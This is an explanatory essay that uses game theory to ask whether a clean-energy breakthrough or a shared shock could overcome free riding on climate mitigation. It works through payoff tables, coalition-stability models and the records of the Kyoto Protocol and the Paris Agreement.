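# Whether a single breakthrough or shared shock could solve collective action problems such as climate mitigation

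## Free riding, coordination and what a breakthrough would have to change

A collective action problem is a situation in which choices that make sense for each member of a group leave everyone worse off than they could be. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a standard example. When one country cuts its emissions, every country benefits but that country bears the whole cost, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, explains fairly precisely why this happens and what would stop it.

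People who despair of negotiation tend to hope for either a breakthrough or a shared shock. A breakthrough is an invention that changes costs and benefits enough to change what countries choose. The favourite candidate is a clean energy source so cheap that no country would refuse it. A shared shock is a sudden event that many countries feel at once, such as a pandemic or an oil crisis, and it might lead them to act together. Whether either could work depends on the kind of game the countries are in.

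A stable climate, like a lighthouse or street lighting, is a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two results of the temptation to free ride. Either some of the group contribute and the rest free ride, or everyone holds back and the good is never provided. The second case is still a free rider problem, even though there is no good for anyone to free ride on.

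Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, turned this into a general claim about groups. He disputed social scientists' usual assumption that people with a common interest will act on it, arguing that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so, even if they all agree on the aim, unless they are coerced or individually rewarded for helping. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the best-known illustration of similar reasoning, a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so he adds another, and so does everyone else. The same reasoning applies when people put waste into a commons rather than take resources out, because a polluter's own share of the harm costs him less than cleaning up his waste would.

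### Five countries

*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) uses an example in which five identical countries each choose whether to contribute to a public good. Each contribution costs the contributor c = 5 and gives every country, including the contributor, a benefit b = 2. A contribution therefore brings the five countries 10 in total at a cost of 5, so the group gains from each one, but the country that contributes gets back only 2 of the 5 it spent.

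| Other countries that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

In every row, a country gets 3 more by staying out than by contributing, a difference equal to c − b. Staying out is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. If all five countries stay out, each gets 0, whereas each would get 5 if all contributed. Universal non-contribution is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Universal contribution is not an equilibrium because any one country could raise its payoff from 5 to 8 by dropping out.

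A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked out the two-player version in 1950. The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. With N countries, the dilemma exists whenever c is greater than b but smaller than N times b, which here means any cost between 2 and 10.

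Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew games of this kind as two lines on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how many other countries contribute, from 0 to 4, and the vertical axis shows one country's payoff. The line for staying out rises from 0 to 8, and the line for contributing rises from −3 to 5. Both slope upward because every country gains from the others' contributions, but contributing always yields 3 less than staying out, so a country does better by staying out however many others contribute. The outcome is wasteful because each country gets 0 when none contribute but would get 5 if all did.

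Schelling also asked how big a group must be for its members to gain by contributing even if everyone else stays out. Here the answer is three. Each member then gets 1, compared with 0 if nobody contributes, and each of the two outsiders gets 6. But a member who left would get 4, so something has to keep the members from leaving.

The example leaves out, among other things, differences in size between countries. A country for which b was 6 would contribute without waiting for others. Olson noticed this in small groups, where the members with the most at stake tend to bear the burden for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding raises a deeper difficulty. Climate change is a free rider problem among nations that persist through time, but perhaps not among living individuals, because the emissions of people who are now old and rich mostly harm the young and the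 future poor. Modelling the problem as a game between countries assumes that governments act for citizens who do not exist yet.

### The dilemma and the coordination game

The entry *prisoners dilemma* on the website GreaterWrong calls the game "an archetypal example of a coordination problem". This usage is common, but it hides a difference that matters a great deal for shared shocks. Snidal (1985), writing about international relations in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the related mistake of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only collective action problem. A coordination game in the strict sense has several equilibria, and each player wants to contribute only if enough others do.

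Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a simple coordination problem. Sweden switched from left to right at 05:00 on Sunday 3 September 1967, while the authorities kept non-essential traffic off the roads. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters had rejected the change, and it required removing or replacing some 350,000 signs. But once drivers expected everyone else to be on the right, none of them had anything to gain from driving on the left.

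In Schelling's diagram of a coordination game, the payoff lines for joining and staying out cross, so joining becomes the better choice once enough others have joined. A group can stay at the worse outcome indefinitely, with everyone waiting for the others to move. To switch, its members need a reason to expect that everyone will switch at once. An announced date can provide that reason, and in principle so can a shared shock. Schelling thought communication alone might be enough, since nobody has a motive to hold back once they expect the others to join.

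The same signal achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. If all five countries watch the same disaster and promise one another to contribute, a country that believes every promise is in the bottom row of the table, where it gets 5 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. A disaster might also change what governments think is at stake. If it convinces every country that each contribution brings twice the benefit it had supposed, b rises to 4. Full contribution is then worth 15 to each country instead of 5, but staying out still beats contributing by 1. The choice would change only if b passed 5.

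Schelling opens with a shock that failed to change behaviour. After a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, who played for Boston, another player, Don Awrey, told *Newsweek* that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said. Schelling remarked that Boston's television viewers knew he did not wear one. One player admitted that he went without a helmet because the others did, and said that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. The case seems to combine free riding and coordination. Some players believed that a helmet put them at a disadvantage, which is a reason to go without one whatever the others do. Others feared ridicule, which would presumably fade as more players wore helmets.

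Schelling distinguished improvements that are self-enforcing "once confidently expected" from those that require coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everybody else's. Within a country the state can coerce, and Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with taxes as the model. A tax of more than 3 on staying out would solve the five-country problem, but no authority above countries exists to collect it. Barrett (2000), an economist who works on treaties, points out that no state has to sign a treaty and nobody can reliably force a state that has signed to comply. In *The Paris Agreement*, a set of slides, Barrett judged the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. If he is right, the breakthrough to look for is one that turns an enforcement problem into a coordination problem or removes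 the dilemma altogether.

### What would change the choice

Hardin opened his article with a remark by J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York that the dilemma of the nuclear arms race "has no technical solution", and he proposed laws and taxes to deal with pollution. An invention can still change b and c, and the five-country example shows roughly how large the change would have to be.

The most direct change is to bring c below b. At c = 1, contributing beats staying out by 1 in every row of the table, so all five countries contribute without a treaty and each gets 9. Halving the cost from 5 to 2.5 would not change any country's choice, even though it would make the good much better value for the group. The condition is also harder to meet when there are more countries. If the same total benefit of 10 is spread over a hundred countries, b shrinks to 0.1 and c has to fall by more than 98 per cent,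 compared with a little over 60 per cent for five countries. For a small country, then, the condition comes close to requiring that clean energy be cheaper than dirty energy before counting any benefit to the climate.

A less dramatic invention could work if those who stay out miss the benefit. Suppose b is still 2 and c is still 5, but outsiders get nothing, however many others contribute. With m other contributors, a country gets 2(m + 1) − 5 by joining and 0 by staying out. It does better by joining when m is greater than 1.5, so it needs at least two others to join. This threshold is an adoption tipping point, the number of other adopters beyond which each remaining player does better by adopting. The game now has two equilibria, nobody in and everybody in, so a shared signal could help countries coordinate on joining.

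Barrett and Dannenberg suggest new technologies with network effects, which become more useful to each adopter as others adopt them. No one can withhold the benefits of a stable climate from a country that pollutes, so the country has to be excluded from something tied to emissions cuts, such as compatible equipment or access to markets. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking a public good to trade produces, at best, a coordination game.

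Exclusion is seldom complete, and the arrangement can tolerate only so much leakage. If each contribution still gives outsiders an amount a, a country joins m others when b(m + 1) − c is greater than am, so the tipping point is (c − b)/(b − a). If outsiders keep half the benefit (a = 1), the tipping point rises from 1.5 to 3. A country is then indifferent when three others have joined and gains from joining only when all four have. If outsiders keep more than five-eighths of the benefit, a country stays out even when all four others join, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

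Countries may also fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. In the version with full exclusion, a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not expects two to join, so joining is worth 1 on average and staying out is worth 0. But the technology that allows exclusion may be a worse way of cutting emissions than the countries would otherwise have picked. A second version therefore adds a penalty of 2 for every adopter. The tipping point rises to 2.5, joining with the same expectations loses 1 on average, and full participation is worth 3 to each country instead of 5. Barrett and Dannenberg tested both versions on groups of students in a laboratory.

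A danger threshold, a level of warming or emissions beyond which a large sudden loss follows, might supply the incentive instead. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) examines how such a threshold affects cooperation. In the original example, a threshold could mean that every country loses 10 unless all five contribute. If the other four contribute, the fifth then gets 5 by contributing and 8 − 10, or −2, by staying out, so full contribution becomes an equilibrium. Any loss greater than 3 would have the same effect. Universal inaction remains an equilibrium, because a lone contributor can't avert the loss. If four contributions are enough to avert the loss, the fifth country stays out and gets 8, whereas it would want to join once an adoption tipping point had been passed. This reasoning also assumes that countries know where the threshold is.

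Repeated play can sustain contributions without a breakthrough or a shared shock. If the five countries meet every year, and all stop contributing for good once anyone drops out, a country that drops out gains 3 once and then loses 5 in every later year. This threat can work if no one knows which year will be the last. But the essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* observes that a repeated dilemma has many equilibria, including permanent mutual defection, which makes it somewhat like a coordination game. A shock could therefore conceivably help players settle on a better equilibrium over many rounds, even if it would be useless in a single round.

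Governments' preferences could also change. The article *Earth stewardship* describes a hypothetical case in which nations prefer to do their part on climate change provided that most others commit too. That preference alone would turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Like the other changes, it would alter the payoffs, but it is harder to bring about deliberately.

### Summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods

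In the five-country example, contributions add up. Economists had generally assumed that all public goods work this way until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to this summation rule. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the player who does least. Disease eradication is an example, because one country where the disease survives can reinfect the rest. A best-shot good, such as an invention, needs only one sufficiently large effort to serve everyone. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with summation, undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A country that does less towards a weakest-link good reduces its own benefit along with everyone else's, while with a best-shot good each country can hope that another will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of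 Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the predicted pattern in the laboratory, but noted that people in general free ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

Emissions cuts are close to a summation good, but a breakthrough that might get countries to make them is a best-shot good, and somebody has to pay for it. Suppose research could lower c from 5 to 1 and every country could use the result for free. All five would then contribute, and each would get 9 instead of 0, a gain of 45 in all. If the research cost less than 9, one country might fund it alone, though each would rather another did. If it cost 20, no single country would fund it, even though the total gain would be more than twice the cost.

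## The argument that emissions cuts cannot be agreed, and how far it holds

Whether the world needs a breakthrough depends on whether countries could agree to cut emissions without one. In *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argues that they could not. He expects warming to bring something like the famine, plague, migration and war that Europe suffered between 1315 and 1648, and he thinks only a new source of very cheap clean energy could prevent it. The economic theory of treaties supports some of his pessimism about agreements, but less firmly than he suggests. Some political scientists doubt that free riding is the main problem.

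### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg begins with the absence of any authority above states and notes that even oil and gas embargoes have repeatedly failed since the days of the League of Nations.

Rosenberg then argues that the real decision-makers in a state are individuals with interests of their own. He infers this from the fact that wars happen, since models in which rational, well-informed states pursue their citizens' welfare imply that wars never would. Public choice theory, which explains policy by the self-interest of politicians and officials, leads him to the same view. Corporations and their owners are in the best position to influence these people's incentives, so he expects governments to serve corporate interests even when most citizens lose. One of his examples is the "resource curse": no treaty has stopped governments from trading away strategic resources when the trade harms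 almost their entire population.

Some states also have unusually strong reasons to keep selling or burning fossil fuels. Russia depends on oil and gas exports, and Rosenberg thinks it would gain from a warmer climate, through more farmland in the north, cheaper transport from eastern Siberia and easier access to its Arctic coast. Australia produces coal and China burns it, so both have an interest in continuing the trade.

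From these premises he concludes that any climate treaty will unravel. He uses Schelling's diagram, in which a country always does better by staying out than by contributing. As countries drop out, those that remain do worse and worse, until they would be better off if nobody had contributed. Rosenberg adds that each defection increases the temptation for the rest to defect. The temptation doesn't increase in the five-country example, where the gain from dropping out is always 3, but his conclusion that universal defection is the only stable outcome doesn't depend on this claim.

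He thinks the way around this is to make climate protection a by-product of buying energy, which people do for their own benefit. He thinks the clean energy would have to be extremely cheap. Once it became cheaper than fossil fuels, any oil, coal and gas left in the ground would be worthless, so their owners would accept any price above the cost of extracting and delivering them. A clean source would therefore have to undercut that cost, which may be far below today's market price.

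Companies and states would also each prefer to wait for somebody else to pay for the invention, because competitors could copy it and governments could steal it. The one exception Rosenberg allows is an inventor whose own return is large enough to justify going ahead even if everyone else copies the result for free. In the same way, one of the five countries might fund research alone if it cost less than 9. Rosenberg suggests fusion power as a possible example, but doubts that it will be cheap enough in time.

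Rosenberg's premises fit together less well than he suggests. If officials serve fuel companies, a country will have weak climate policy whether or not it hopes to free ride on other countries. Rosenberg tries to connect corporate influence with free riding by treating companies, rather than states, as the players. But an oil company that lobbies against a carbon tax is protecting its revenue, and would presumably do so even if no other country cut emissions.

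Russia, as he describes it, isn't really a free rider either, because a country that gains from warming has a negative b. It would refuse to cut its emissions even if its refusal brought down the whole treaty, and no bargain limited to emissions could win it over. But if clean energy were cheap, the country's customers could stop buying its fuel without its consent, which seems to be one of the better reasons to hope for a breakthrough.

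Rosenberg concedes in a footnote that keeping warming below a fixed level may be a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each could catch a hare alone. He thinks Russia, China and Australia would still choose not to cooperate. He also concedes that the tools of game theory are "relatively blunt and predictively unreliable" without good data on what the players want and know. His claim that defection is the only stable outcome therefore holds for one particular game, played once.

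### Why a coalition might stop at three members

Economists reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion without assuming that companies control governments. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would join an environmental treaty if each was free to stay out, and found that the number was usually small. They took the method from research on cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high prices without limiting its own output. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) sets out a simple version in which no more than three countries join.

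In this version, countries choose how much to cut as well as whether to join. Each unit of abatement, meaning emissions avoided, brings every country a benefit b, and each successive unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts until one more unit would cost it b. If it cuts x units beyond that point, the extra units cost it bx + (k/2)x², where k measures how steeply the cost per unit rises. Its own benefit from them is bx, so its net cost is (k/2)x². Every other country gains bx.

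Suppose that m countries form a coalition and choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. One more unit from a member brings b to each of the m − 1 others and costs the member kx, so they stop when kx equals (m − 1)b. Each member's extra cut is therefore

x = (m − 1)b/k.

A member gains (m − 1)²b²/k from the other members' cuts and pays half that amount for its own, for a net gain of (m − 1)²b²/(2k). If it leaves, it pays nothing, but the remaining m − 1 members reduce their cuts to (m − 2)b/k each, so it gains (m − 1)(m − 2)b²/k. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if m − 1 is at least 2(m − 2), which means m must be 3 or less.

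The table gives the extra cuts in units of b/k and the payoffs in units of b²/k.

| Members | Extra cut by each member | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

A country that leaves a coalition of ten saves 40.5 in costs. The other nine then cut 8 units each instead of 9, so the leaver loses only 9 from their smaller cuts. A country that leaves a coalition of three saves 2 and loses 2, so members are just willing to stay. A coalition of three achieves very little if there are many countries. With a hundred countries, it produces a total gain of 588, compared with 490,050 if all of them cooperated.

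The number of members does not depend on b or k, so an invention that halves k doubles what every country cuts, inside the coalition and outside it, but leaves the coalition with three members. A modest invention is therefore worth having even if no treaty follows. In the earlier five-country example, halving the cost changed nothing, because each country could only contribute fully or not at all.

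Eliminating emissions this way is much harder. Cheap technology can replace agreement in this model, but only if it is very cheap. A country acting alone cuts its emissions by b/k, so it stops emitting only when b/k is as large as everything it would otherwise emit. If a hundred countries cooperated fully, each would cut a hundred times as much, so they could eliminate their emissions with a technology whose costs rose a hundred times as steeply.

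The figure of three depends on the particular shapes of the cost and benefit curves, and Harstad cites work by Karp and Simon (2013) that identifies other shapes for which large coalitions are stable. The model also allows only one coalition, although several groups of three could exist side by side, and it leaves out trade sanctions against outsiders, which can enlarge a coalition. Differences between countries often make cooperation harder, though payments from some members to others may help. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) analysed countries that differ only in population and found that at most two form a coalition, typically the two largest.

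Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows that the limit can be much higher or lower when countries either contribute fully or not at all. For example, suppose that three countries in the five-country example, with b = 2 and c = 5, sign a treaty and decide together whether to contribute. If they contribute, each gets 1. If one left, the other two would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 0. The treaty is stable because the remaining members would want to carry out the threat to stop contributing. A treaty with four members is not stable, because if one left, the other three would continue and the leaver would get 6 instead of 3.

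All five countries stay in only if four would not gain by continuing without the fifth, which requires c to be at least 8. Universal cooperation is therefore stable at c = 9, where each country gains only 1, but not at c = 5, where each would gain 5. Barrett found that this pattern holds generally. The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and can be below three or as high as 200, but all the world's countries can sustain it only when they have little to gain from it.

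An invention that falls short of a breakthrough can therefore raise emissions. If c falls from 5 to 2.5, two countries can gain by contributing without the rest, so the stable treaty shrinks from three members to two. Emissions rise, and the total gain for the five countries stays at 15 despite the better technology. Only when c falls below 2 do all five contribute. Real countries can choose how much to cut, which makes this result less likely, but cheaper abatement doesn't necessarily make a treaty easier to sustain.

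### Repeated play and credible punishment

Governments' repeated dealings with one another weaken Rosenberg's conclusion considerably. According to a set of results known as folk theorems, players who are patient enough can sustain full cooperation in a game that repeats without a known end. Patience here means a high discount factor, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today.

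Harstad applies this to the treaty model, with the threat that any defection ends cooperation for good. With five countries, each gets 8 in every period by complying. A country that cheats saves its own cost of 8, so it gets 16 once and then nothing. If the discount factor is δ, complying is worth 8/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 16 when δ is at least one half. The same condition applies to a coalition of any size, because a member's costs are always half of what it receives from the others.

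A discount factor of one half is easy to reach if periods are short. A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gives next year's payoff a weight of about 0.95, and the weight falls to one half only if other governments take 14 years to notice the cheating and respond. Poor monitoring raises the required discount factor, to two thirds if other governments have only an even chance of ever detecting a defection.

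Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, nevertheless think it unrealistic to assume that governments are patient enough for folk theorems to apply. In their model, countries invest in technology before they decide how much to emit. A country with plenty of renewable energy gains less by breaking its promise, so the best treaty makes countries invest more in green technology than would otherwise be efficient, and the most reluctant countries have to invest the most. A cheaper clean technology could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce well before it made the treaty unnecessary. They also find that a treaty between similar countries is harder to sustain if they can benefit from one another's technology without paying for it, which is a complication if a breakthrough spreads freely.

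Barrett objects to the punishment, which requires the other 99 countries to abandon cooperation for good if one of a hundred cheats. They could instead form a coalition without the cheater and get 4,802 each per period, in the table's units. They would be very tempted to renegotiate, and a country that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment. Barrett therefore counts a treaty as self-enforcing only if the countries that have to punish a defector would not all prefer to skip the punishment. With that requirement, full cooperation is again limited to a "small" number of countries, however patient they are. He argues that participation is a harder problem than compliance, because a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter members from breaking its rules.

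### What the others do when one country leaves

The three-country result assumes that when one member leaves, the others carry on with slightly smaller cuts. In the 1990s, the economists Chander and Tulkens assumed instead that the coalition dissolves and every country acts alone. A country that leaves a coalition of ten then gets 0 instead of 72, so it prefers to stay and get 40.5. A coalition of any size can hold together under this assumption. But the nine others could get 32 each by continuing without the leaver, and it's not obvious why they would give that up.

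A less extreme possibility is that countries are farsighted, meaning that each considers who else would leave after it did. Suppose that countries can leave a coalition but not rejoin. A coalition of three is stable, but a coalition of four loses a member. A coalition of five is stable because each member gets a payoff of 8. If one left, it could expect a second to follow, and it would get only 6 as an outsider to the remaining coalition of three. Coalitions of six and seven are not stable. Their members get 12.5 and 18, but a country that leaves can expect the coalition to shrink to five, which would give it 20 as an outsider. Members of a coalition of eight get 24.5, so they stay.

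Harstad reports that the next stable sizes are 13 and 20, based on Ray and Vohra (2001). Both figures depend on the assumption that countries that leave can form smaller coalitions of their own. Farsighted countries can thus sustain much larger treaties than short-sighted ones, but the reasoning gives no grounds for expecting a treaty of 20 rather than 3.

Battaglini and Harstad (2016) found another route to large coalitions, which Harstad summarises. Members agree on emissions and on how long the treaty will last, but each country decides how much to invest in green technology. When a new negotiation is near, countries invest little, because a country that has already built plenty of renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply and will end up with a smaller allowance. This hold-up problem, as economists call it, usually makes short treaties inefficient, but here it helps deter free riding.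 If every expected member joins, they sign a long treaty. If one stays out, the others may sign a short one in the hope that it will join next time. Until then they invest no more than they would without a treaty, so the absent country gains less from staying out.

The size of the coalition depends on how steeply the cost of green investment rises compared with the loss from using less energy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formulas allow up to 21 members if the two rise equally steeply, but only 4 if the cost of investment rises twice as steeply. Cheaper green technology can therefore enlarge a coalition here, unlike in the simple model. But if green investment becomes very important to the solution, a short treaty is so wasteful that the members would rather sign a long one without the absent country, so their threat to sign a short one is no longer credible. The result also depends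 on the order of decisions. Harstad cites Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), in which a different order removes the hold-up problem and the coalition is small again.

All these models show that cooperation is possible, but they do not show that it will happen. Because the repeated game has many equilibria, a country's choice depends on what it expects from the others. In the five-country example with a discount factor of 0.6, suppose a country expects the other four either all to comply with a treaty or all to ignore it. If it complies and they do not, it loses 8 before giving up. It should therefore comply only if it thinks the chance that they will comply is at least two in three. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance is enough.

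Even a treaty that every country would obey may never get started, particularly if governments are impatient. Countries also disagree about which good equilibrium they want, since each would like the others to make more of the cuts. Harstad suggests viewing negotiations as a way to settle on a good equilibrium. But he also notes that when laboratory games are complex and change over time, people often use simple strategies that respond to the current state and ignore how it came about. Players who use such strategies do not punish others for having cheated.

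### Is free riding the main obstacle?

Aklin and Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that all this theory focuses on the wrong conflict. They see climate politics mainly as a struggle within countries between groups that gain from climate policy and groups that lose. If free riding were the main obstacle, they argued, governments would adjust their policies to what other countries did, and would do nothing without a treaty that limited free riding. They reviewed governments' policies and found neither pattern.

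Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action imply neither of these things, so the evidence cannot count against the models. The treaty model above supports their reply, since a country outside the coalition still cuts b/k, whatever the others do. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) responded in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* and, as the title suggests, maintained their position. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic. But if free riding is compatible both with governments that act alone and with governments that ignore one another, supporters of the free-riding theory need other evidence for it.

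Schmidt and colleagues tested for free riding using carbon prices from 2020. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores the damage that its emissions do abroad. It would therefore set a carbon price equal to the damage that one more tonne does at home, and if countries are otherwise alike, that damage is proportional to population. The United States has roughly thirty times as many people as Sweden, so its price would be about thirty times as high. They found no such effect of population, even after allowing for differences in income, expected climate damage and other factors. This is fairly direct evidence against the standard model, but it doesn't rule out free riding altogether, because countries also cut emissions through subsidies and regulations, which carbon prices don't measure.

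Schmidt and colleagues also cite two surveys of experts. Kornek and colleagues (2020) asked people involved in the UN climate negotiations and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change what stood in the way of climate policy. Overall, respondents rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle, and fewer gave a high rating to free riding than to most other obstacles listed. In the other survey, researchers who had published on carbon pricing recommended higher prices for a country acting alone than for the whole world, provided the country could charge for the carbon in its imports. These researchers were advising a country to do more than its share rather than free ride, but governments may not follow their advice.

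Research on public opinion is more mixed. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2021), in *Improving Public Support for Climate Action Through Multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a hypothetical carbon tax. About 53 per cent supported it if their country acted alone, and about 60 per cent if other major economies did the same. The difference nearly disappeared among people who had read that the tax would avoid only a few of the harms of climate change. Bechtel and colleagues treat the result as evidence that voters care what other countries do.

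But voters who are more willing to pay when others pay are behaving, at least to some extent, as they would in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so this is not quite evidence of free riding. A further experiment, which added the United States, complicates this interpretation. Respondents liked a policy more if other countries put more of the money into reducing emissions, but less if it cost households in those countries more. The cost to their own household mattered about three times as much.

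The working paper *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* compares pledges under the Paris Agreement. For every tonne that the United States pledged to cut, the rest of the world pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. The paper takes this as a sign that American pledges may prompt other countries to make their own. The ratio alone can't show that one caused the other. The United States produces roughly an eighth of global emissions, so the ratio would be about 7 if every country had simply pledged the same percentage cut. Countries also have little need to free ride when making pledges, because they can do so later by failing to keep them.

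The disagreement matters for policy because the two problems need different remedies. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that trade sanctions might work best if free riding is the main obstacle. If governments mostly fear that their industries will lose business to foreign competitors, a charge on carbon-intensive imports may be enough.

This disagreement also affects what a breakthrough would have to achieve. If Rosenberg is right, clean energy has to become so cheap that fossil fuel owners cannot compete even by selling at cost, and a smaller fall in cost does little good. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, a smaller fall could change policy by making climate measures less painful for voters and giving more companies and workers a stake in clean energy. But coal mine owners and workers would have strong reason to fight an invention that made the mines worthless, so a government might have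 to compensate them even if the new energy was cheaper for everyone else.

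## Climate treaties from Kyoto to Antalya

The two main treaties on greenhouse gas emissions, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, both had to work with the costs and benefits that countries already faced. Kyoto set binding targets for a few countries, while Paris lets nearly every country choose its own target. Neither treaty penalizes countries that stay out, so together they give a fair idea of what negotiation achieves without a breakthrough.

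### Kyoto's binding targets

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries promised to bring their combined emissions for 2008 to 2012 at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The targets were cuts of 8 per cent for the European Union, 7 per cent for the United States, and 6 per cent each for Canada and Japan. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. Only 37 countries ended up with binding commitments, according to Harstad.

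The United States, the largest of the intended members, never joined. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and no president ever asked it to ratify the protocol. Russia joined but did not have to cut its emissions. It had promised only to keep them at their 1990 level, and its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet Union broke up that it had permits left over to sell.

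Canada ratified the protocol in 2002, but its emissions stayed well above their 1990 level. The government announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it took effect a year later, about two weeks before Canada's target period ended. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Other governments criticised Canada but did little else. The protocol's penalty for missing a target was to deduct 1.3 tonnes from a country's next allowance for every tonne of excess. But each country had to agree to its next allowance, so the penalty could only affect a country that meant to stay.

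Economists disagree about how much Kyoto reduced emissions even in the countries it bound. Countries that care about the climate are more likely to accept targets and might have cut their emissions anyway, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, addressed this by using membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign of a country's general willingness to join treaties. They estimated that a Kyoto commitment lowered domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, found a similar reduction by estimating what the members would have emitted without the treaty. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, compared the largest emitters among the bound countries with weighted combinations of unbound ones and found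 very little evidence of any reduction.

The effect on world emissions was probably smaller still. Aichele and Felbermayr found that members' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, did not fall. Members emitted less at home, but producing their imports caused more emissions abroad. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

This kind of leakage makes the dilemma worse. In the five-country example, a contribution costs 5 and brings total benefits of 10. If half of the emissions each country cuts reappear abroad, the total benefit drops to 5, which equals the cost, and the group as a whole gains nothing. A treaty with few members therefore leaves outsiders free to emit and also loses part of its members' cuts to leakage.

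### Why a shallower treaty might attract more members

Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Countries must have targets but are not required to meet them. Diplomats call this arrangement pledge and review. The agreement attracted 195 signatories.

Harstad offers an explanation for the difference in membership. In the treaty model that produced a limit of three countries, each member gives the other members' payoffs as much weight as its own. Under pledge and review, Harstad supposes, the weight is some smaller number, w. It doesn't fall to zero, because a country that is unsure whether the others will accept, ratify or obey the agreement may offer slightly more than it would like in order to keep the deal alive. Each member's extra cut then becomes

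x = w(m − 1)b/k.

In units of b²/k, a member gets w(1 − w/2)(m − 1)² by staying. If it leaves, it gets w(m − 1)(m − 2). Staying is at least as good as leaving when

m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

With w = 1, the formula again gives the limit of three. A smaller w makes membership less burdensome, so more countries are willing to stay. The next table applies the formula to a world of a hundred identical countries, in the same units as before.

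| Weight on other members' payoffs (w) | Largest stable membership | Extra cut by each member | Total gain for all 100 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 588 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 980 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2 | 2,156 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 4,116 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1.98 | 19,406 |

Each member cuts about the same amount in every row, because the larger membership makes up for the smaller weight. The shallowest treaty is worth 33 times as much to the world as the three-member treaty because every country joins it. But full cooperation would require each country to cut 99 units and would be worth 490,050, so the shallowest treaty achieves about 4 per cent of the possible gain. Once every country has joined, lowering w further only makes the cuts smaller.

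The comparison also changes if some countries would join a treaty whatever its terms. Harstad gives the example of European Union members, which cannot easily opt out when the rest of the EU takes part. If there were 16 such countries in the example and they bargained with w = 1, the total gain would be 21,960 even if nobody else joined, which is more than a hundred countries making weaker commitments would achieve.

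Harstad suggests that this is why governments preferred binding targets in the 1990s and pledges in the 2010s. By then emerging economies had become too important to leave out, and some of Kyoto's original members no longer wanted binding targets. The account is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has measured w and, as Harstad notes, two treaties are too few to learn much from.

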